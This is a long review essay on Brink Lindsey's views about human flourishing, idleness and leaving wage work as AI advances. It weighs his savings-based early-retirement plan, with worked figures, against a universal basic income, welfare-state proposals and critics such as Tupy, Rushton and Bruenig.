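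Tupy points out that obesity has started to fall in the United States because of drugs like Ozempic, and Lindsey agrees. This is awkward for Lindsey's claim that people can't outsource a good life because it takes self-discipline, since these patients have improved their health with a weekly injection. Tupy imagines parents similarly countering falling IQ scores by selecting embryos for intelligence. Lindsey replies that someone would still have to arouse the clever child's curiosity. His argument is stronger here, because no injection can give anyone the experience of having read *Middlemarch*.

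### What humans are for

Lindsey answers the question in his title by saying that humans are for "making and taking care of other human beings and enjoying their company", and for exploring the world and trying to understand it. He bases this on his view that people by nature need intimacy and belonging but are also curious, competitive and aggressive, a mixture Kant called "unsocial sociability".

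Lindsey wants more people and a thriving natural world. He thinks Earth has room for a limited number of flourishing communities, so he hopes humans will eventually carry life to other planets.

Caring for people should remain a human role even if AI improves a great deal. A hospital patient may want a visit from a particular friend, and a more attentive machine wouldn't be a better version of that friend. Exploration is harder to defend. Lindsey accepts that machines may come to understand the universe far better than unaided humans could, and says the point is to enrich human experience. Much of human exploration might then be learning what machines already know. Students and tourists enjoy something similar, but many scientists want to be the first to discover something.

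Lindsey admits that nobody can settle such questions and that his answers are "statements of faith". So even if he is right that comfort makes people less capable, he may have no argument that would persuade someone who prefers comfort.

### The man in the basement

Tupy describes a man who lives in his basement, plays a lot of games, smokes a lot of pot and is perfectly satisfied. Tupy finds this life appalling but asks who he is to say that the man isn't living well. He also asks how Lindsey's future would be any better than the present if 10 percent of able-bodied men chose to live this way.

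In an essay of 7 April 2026, Lindsey accuses the progress movement, a loose group of writers and technologists who want faster innovation and growth, of avoiding such questions. He argues that its members think about better means but ignore better ends, so they can't explain what is wrong with the world of *WALL-E*. He includes venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in this criticism. He attributes this neglect of ends partly to the members' privileged social position and partly to liberal neutrality, the principle that the state shouldn't favor one idea of the good life over another.

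Geoffrey Manne, the president of a policy research center in Oregon, replied to Lindsey in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Grow the Pie, Skip the Sermon*. He says that Lindsey's prescription would pull the movement in the wrong direction and that the intellectual tradition behind it has a troubling recent record in policy, though he admits that he hadn't yet read the book. Glock (2026), in *‘The Permanent Problem’ Review*, makes a related complaint that critics of consumption attack only the goods they personally consider unnecessary. This complaint has some force, since an author like Lindsey would naturally think that people should read more books. But the Turkish students' worse exam results don't depend on anyone's opinion of books.

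Lindsey answered Manne on 30 June in "The limits of liberal neutrality". He had been thinking about the subject for years. In *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians contributor takes up a question Lindsey had just posed: "If liberal neutrality does have limits, where are they?"

The answer depends partly on whom the principle applies to. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* applies it to political officials, who shouldn't take sides between citizens' competing moral visions, at least within limits. Lindsey is not an official, so he can call life in the basement a waste without violating it. Tupy agrees that a pluralist can still tell a boy to put down the video games and go outside. But Lindsey also says he wants to "structure things" so that good choices are easier, and if a legislature does that, officials may well be taking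 sides.

His best defense may be a remark he makes in passing, that capitalism gives people what they want but not yet what they "want to want". This would let him judge people's choices by their own standards rather than his. For example, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their friends stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, give it up. A government or a college could help those students without deciding what a good life is. Tupy's man is different because he already has what he wants to want.

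Lindsey replies directly to Tupy by distinguishing a flourishing person from a flourishing society. A society can't flourish unless enough people have children, even though any one person can flourish without them. He adds that a free society must let some people choose badly. This reply deals well with the 10 percent, because a country can flourish with some of its men in basements, but it doesn't show that those men are living badly. Lindsey defines flourishing as developing one's capacities, which implies that they are, but they can reject that definition.

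The distinction would also help Lindsey less if AI became very capable. Societies have usually had a practical reason to object to idleness, since somebody else has to grow the food. If machines did most of the work, a country could support far more men in basements, and the remaining practical objections would be that it still needed children and competent voters. Lindsey could say the country was wasting its potential, but he would again be relying on his faith.

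His case is stronger for children. A public school can't be neutral about whether its students learn to read and concentrate, and most liberals don't want it to be. A boy who never learns to do either may still end up content living in a basement, but he will have had fewer alternatives.

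## What would he put in place of mass employment?

Tupy's man in the basement has free time and enough to live on, and Lindsey fears that a country could end up with millions like him. His December 2025 essay "Back to the future" describes two ways mass employment could end badly. In the "bang" scenario, AI and robots eliminate most jobs, and the layoffs cause massive financial hardship. In the "whimper" scenario, a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement, removes the hardship, but people lose any productive purpose and sink into idleness.

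Lindsey wants people to leave work by choice, whereas in both futures machines push them out. In a companion essay for the Niskanen Center, he compares leaving by choice to graduating and pictures many people retiring in their 30s and 40s.

### Free labor

Lindsey takes his model from the early Republican Party. At the country's founding, Americans ranked wage earners with servants and apprentices, because a master could order them around and take away their living. Thomas Jefferson's ideal of a free man was a farmer who worked his own land. The Republicans of the 1850s also prized independence, but they saw wage work as a way to reach it. Under their ideal of free labor, as Abraham Lincoln described it, a penniless beginner works for wages for a while, saves enough to buy tools or land, works for himself, and eventually hires another beginner.

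The party tried to keep that path open by giving away western land under the Homestead Act of 1862. Speculators and companies got most of it, and only about a quarter went to actual homesteaders. Most poor city workers didn't know how to farm and couldn't afford the equipment. The Knights of Labor, the largest American labor organization of the century, hoped that worker-owned cooperatives would replace wage labor, but most couldn't compete with companies that had investors. By the 1890s the main unions had settled for better pay.

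Lindsey thinks it was worth it for workers to give up their freedom on the job as long as wages were lifting people out of poverty. Now, he argues, higher incomes mostly buy extra comforts, so workers give up that freedom without getting a better life after hours.

He restated the ideal for Labor Day in September 2026, in the online magazine The UnPopulist. He kept the history almost word for word but dropped "bang," "whimper," AI and the whole plan for leaving work. The shorter version ends with industrialization's victory, which is an odd ending for a call for revival. But it shows that his objection to lifelong wage work doesn't depend on AI.

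Lincoln said that anyone who remained a hired laborer for life had a dependent nature or was improvident, foolish or unusually unlucky. Within a few decades, millions of factory workers were in that position because they had no affordable way out. Lindsey's plan relies on saving, so it could lead people to pass the same unfair judgment on those who can't save.

### Twelve years of work

Lindsey would offer workers a lower cost of living, much as the Republicans offered them land. In *The next level of rich*, Lindsey (2023) looks for what could get cheaper in the American household budget. Food fell from 29.7 percent of consumer spending in 1950 to 12.4 percent by the time he wrote, and clothing fell from 11.5 percent to 2.6, but housing rose from 27.2 percent to 33.8. Housing's share rose partly because homes have grown, but he also blames zoning rules that keep housing scarce and a construction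 industry whose productivity seems to have been falling for decades. He wants governments to free up land and let builders try new designs and methods on undeveloped sites.

Transportation takes another 16.4 percent. Lindsey thinks that self-driving taxis could replace most private cars, which spend nearly all their time parked, and that cheap clean energy would cut fuel bills. Health care and education account for almost 10 percent, and he hopes AI tutors and personal "healthbots" will replace much of what schools and clinics now charge for.

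Lower costs let a household save more each year and reduce the fund it needs. In an invented example, a household takes home $80,000 a year and wants savings of 25 times its yearly spending, which would cover that spending without shrinking at a return of 4 percent after inflation. If the household spends $60,000 a year, it saves $20,000 and needs $1.5 million, which takes about 35 years of wage work. If it could live just as well on $30,000, it would save $50,000 a year and need only $750,000. That would take about 12 years, so a couple who started at 25 could stop at 37.

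With these assumptions, the number of years is ln(pay ÷ yearly savings) ÷ ln(1.04), which means that only the share of pay saved matters:

| Take-home pay | Yearly spending | Yearly savings | Fund needed | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $1,500,000 | 35 |
| $80,000 | $42,000 | $38,000 | $1,050,000 | 19 |
| $80,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 | 12 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $750,000 | 35 |

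Halving a household's budget would be hard. By Lindsey's figures, housing, transportation, health care and education make up about 60 percent of spending. If all four cost half as much and nothing else changed, the household would still spend about $42,000 and need 19 years to save enough to retire. Getting down to $30,000 would require those four costs to fall by more than 80 percent. The example also ignores taxes on investment returns and the health insurance that many American employers help pay for. Someone who retired at 37 would have to wait 28 years for Medicare.

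People may also prefer to spend the gains. Lindsey says they have usually taken some of their higher income as leisure and some as consumption. He cites the economic historian Robert Fogel's estimate that average lifetime hours of paid work fell by about a third, from 182,100 in 1880 to 122,400 in 1995. Americans became several times richer over the same period. Lindsey also grants that people's idea of a decent standard of living rises with wealth. His movement would have to persuade them to stop raising it, at least for a while.

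### Back to the household

The rest of the plan covers how people would spend their time. Families and neighbors would take back child care, schooling and elder care, which they have largely handed over to markets and the state. Doing this work themselves would further lower their expenses.

Lindsey begins with what people can already do. About 15 to 20 percent of workers now work from home, up from a low of around 2 percent. People who don't have to live near an office could move close to friends and relatives, on the same street or in the same building, and watch one another's children. He would also relax the zoning rules that restrict home businesses. He imagines communities later building houses with 3D printers, growing vegetables indoors and getting power from solar panels or small reactors. Parents would teach with the help of AI tutors. Robots would help with what he calls, in the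 Human Progress interview, the "grislier aspects" of looking after failing bodies.

Lindsey calls this economic independence. People would need employers, big markets and the government less because they would rely more on people they know. In *Economic independence vs the alternatives*, Lindsey (2023) distinguishes the idea from the communes of the 1960s and 1970s, almost all of which dissolved, and from the "degrowth" movement. He wants capitalism to keep running in the background and supply the technology.

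Lindsey expects care work to be much lighter when everyone is home all day and neighbors keep an eye on the children. But American mothers still do far more child care than fathers, so some households might gain their independence mainly through extra unpaid work by the mother.

### Why not just send everyone a check?

A UBI would also free people from bad jobs, and they wouldn't have to save for 12 years first. In 2023 Lindsey called its goals quite similar to his own, but he objected that a UBI of any size is "still just a check". It doesn't teach anyone a skill or give them friends they can count on, and he feared that for many people it would only make life on the margins more bearable. He also doubted that a large UBI could pass, because it would need a powerful egalitarian movement and he couldn't see where one would come from. Even so, he wanted some country to try it.

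He was harsher about a government job guarantee. He didn't believe anyone could run a good workplace that had to accept every applicant and could never fire anyone, and he thought make-work would be worse than a check. But he liked the idea of a national service corps for jobs such as disaster relief and conservation.

In "Back to the future", Lindsey adds an argument from the free-labor tradition. Some supporters say a UBI would make people less dependent on employers. He replies that it would make them completely dependent on the government, and that modern surveillance would strongly tempt officials to abuse this power.

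That is a serious worry about benefits that officials can grant or refuse case by case, but less so about a payment that everyone receives by law. Millions of retired Americans live mostly on Social Security, and few people think of them as servants. Savings aren't safe from politics either, since inflation or a new tax can shrink them. But someone with shares in many companies and some money abroad depends less on any one government than someone living on its monthly check.

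DeLong and Yglesias think being retired carries better standing than being unemployed. Lindsey could make more of this as another advantage of savings. A 40-year-old living on her own savings could plausibly call herself retired, but if she lived on a UBI, her neighbors might call her unemployed.

### What he thought in 2014

Lindsey has worried about idleness for years, but he used to think more paid work was the cure. He made that case in *Why Living on the Dole Is Bad for You*, first published on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians on 27 June 2014. He was replying to the philosopher Jessica Flanigan, a supporter of UBI who had criticized his views there the week before. He feared that a UBI would encourage "mass idleness" among less-skilled people, and he preferred wage subsidies, which top up low pay and so go only to people with jobs.

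Marginal Revolution's *Why Brink Lindsey opposes a guaranteed annual income* (2014) quotes some of his evidence. In a German study, people eventually got over most major life events, including the death of a spouse, but showed little sign of adapting to unemployment even after five years. Two studies found that single mothers became happier when they left welfare for jobs after American welfare reform imposed work requirements. Other research found little change in recipients' material well-being.

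He also compared how employed and jobless men spent their days in 2013, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Is Living on the Dole Bad for You?* (2014). Employed men worked an average of 6.43 hours a day. Jobless men spent less than one of those hours on extra housework, child care, exercise, socializing and civic or religious activities combined. They slept an hour longer than employed men and watched two more hours of television.

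By 2023 Lindsey considered wage subsidies a form of short-term relief. He thought that in the long run they would preserve bad jobs, much as price supports preserve farms, and he saw no reason to keep those jobs. In 2025 he made ending lifelong mass employment a goal. He mentioned wage subsidies in a footnote, along with one-time grants of capital, as temporary help toward independence. His aim had changed from drawing people into low-paid jobs to helping them leave such jobs for good.

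Lindsey still fears idleness, and he never thought a paycheck was essential. Even in 2014 he wrote that people could thrive without one, though he considered a job the most reliable source of purpose for most working-age adults. He was also never completely against UBI. Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2014) quotes him as saying that he would replace the existing system with a UBI if he had a magic wand.

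The television-viewing figures are a problem for his own plan. Some of those men were presumably ill or retired, so the figures don't show what a healthy man of 37 would do. But such a man would have the same empty day whether he lived on savings or on a UBI. Lindsey answers that people who leave work to join family and friends will have duties. People who can save hard for 12 years are also likely to be more disciplined than most, so the plan is more likely to work for those who choose it, but less likely to reach the people he was worried about in 2014.

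In his reply for Equitable Growth, DeLong similarly argued that wage subsidies give nothing to people who don't respond to them, though those people may need help the most. He also offered himself as evidence that unearned money needn't do harm. He estimated that his rich grandfather's money had been worth about $15,000 a year to him since birth, and he thought it had made him more willing to take risks and less pressed to do boring things for money. Lindsey wants people to have roughly this kind of independence.

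### If wages fall first

Lindsey's plan works best if living costs fall while people can still earn good money, but AI could cut pay before costs fall. Suppose the household in the example has learned to live on $30,000, but its pay drops to $40,000 before it has saved anything. It again needs 35 years of saving. If the pay cut comes after six years of saving $50,000, the household has about $330,000 and needs roughly 14 more years. If its jobs disappear at that point instead, the money will last about 15 years.

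Costs could easily fall more slowly than wages. A company can adopt an AI system in months, but cities take years to change their zoning and builders take decades to replace a country's houses. Many homeowners will resist cheaper housing because it lowers the value of their own homes. Rushton recalls President Trump saying that he didn't want house prices to fall, and sees the same attitude, though unspoken, in his own progressive college town.

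Anyone whose work is already worth less than the social minimum has little chance to save. Lindsey offers them only the grants and subsidies in his footnote. A grant of $100,000 would bring in $4,000 a year at 4 percent, which is useful but far from enough for independence. Giving $750,000 to each of America's roughly 130 million households would cost nearly $100 trillion, about three years of the country's output. A grant near that size would need the same egalitarian movement that he can't find for a UBI.

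Faster AI would be better for people who already own shares. If companies replace workers with machines, more of their revenue can go to shareholders, so a household with savings might get back some of what it loses in pay. But most owners of the machines would then be people who had saved or inherited money before wages fell. Bruenig points out that under capitalism a small percentage of people ends up with most of the wealth. He doubts that a few AI companies could take a huge share of national income, because they face fierce competition. When he wrote, one service offered 650 language models, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could run many of them for free.

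Free models would matter for Lindsey's plan too. A family that rents its tutor, care robot and taxi rides from one company depends on that company's terms, much as a worker depends on an employer. Even when the family saves on transportation, it does so by giving up a car it owned. A neighborhood that ran a free model on its own computers would be closer to the independence of Jefferson's farmers.

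Some politicians would rather have the public own the machines. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the federal government to take 50 percent of the major AI companies, a stake worth $7 trillion. Divided among 130 million households, that comes to about $54,000 each, or a little over $2,000 a year at 4 percent. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, describes growing support for an "AI dividend" and complains that such plans neglect full employment, which he thinks should be the goal. Lindsey's objection to a UBI would apply to any dividend from a fund that the government controls, but it would have less force if the government gave people the shares outright.

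### Rushton, Tupy and Bruenig

According to Rushton, Lindsey suggests in the book small, newly planned towns for people who can't get the remaining jobs in the big centers. Residents would do as much as possible locally and give up some familiar comforts. Rushton supports experiments in living, but he says that frontier communities can turn out very badly and that plenty of people would like to be dictator of one. He thinks existing towns can provide the face-to-face life that he and Lindsey both want.

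In his December essay, Lindsey partly answers this objection by saying the plan could also work in city blocks and suburbs. But he can't easily give up on new towns, because he is counting on undeveloped land for much of the fall in housing costs. He also told Human Progress that different communities should be free to set their own rules. That freedom would suit people who share the local values, but a would-be dictator would want it too. A lot would depend on how easily residents could leave and take their savings with them.

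Tupy doubts that people will take back these duties while the welfare state performs them. A family that turns down a free public school still pays taxes for it, so it pays twice. Tupy would change the incentives by telling people that the job is now theirs. Lindsey replies that societies could outgrow the welfare state. If communities took care of their own children and old people and liked the results, demand for benefits would fall, and taxes could then fall too.

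The growth of homeschooling is some evidence for Lindsey's view, since those parents gave up free schooling. But Tupy is right that the first families to leave lose the most, because their taxes won't fall until many others have left too. Governments can reduce this problem without abolishing existing programs. German long-term care insurance, for example, lets people who need care at home take cash instead of professional services, and they can pass the cash on to relatives who look after them.

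Bruenig sees no need for a new kind of society. He notes that Americans already go from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and says that generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, and universal health care, child care and education could make that relatively painless. If AI concentrates wealth, governments can tax that wealth or own more of it. His programs would help someone who lost a job tomorrow and had no savings, which is one great advantage over Lindsey's plan.

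Lindsey accepts the welfare state, so he has no reason to oppose all of this. Universal health care would help people retire at 40. But free child care mostly helps parents keep their jobs, and Lindsey wants more of them at home. A child allowance would suit both men, since parents could use it to pay for day care or to work less. Bruenig limits his claim to the distribution of money. He says other effects of AI, such as chatbot companions replacing real friends, will probably each need their own solution.

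Lindsey cites a poll in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to deal with AI unemployment by creating good-paying jobs, while 17 percent favored direct income support. This fits his view that a UBI would be hard to pass. But he would have to persuade people to save up and leave their jobs, when most of the people polled were asking for jobs.
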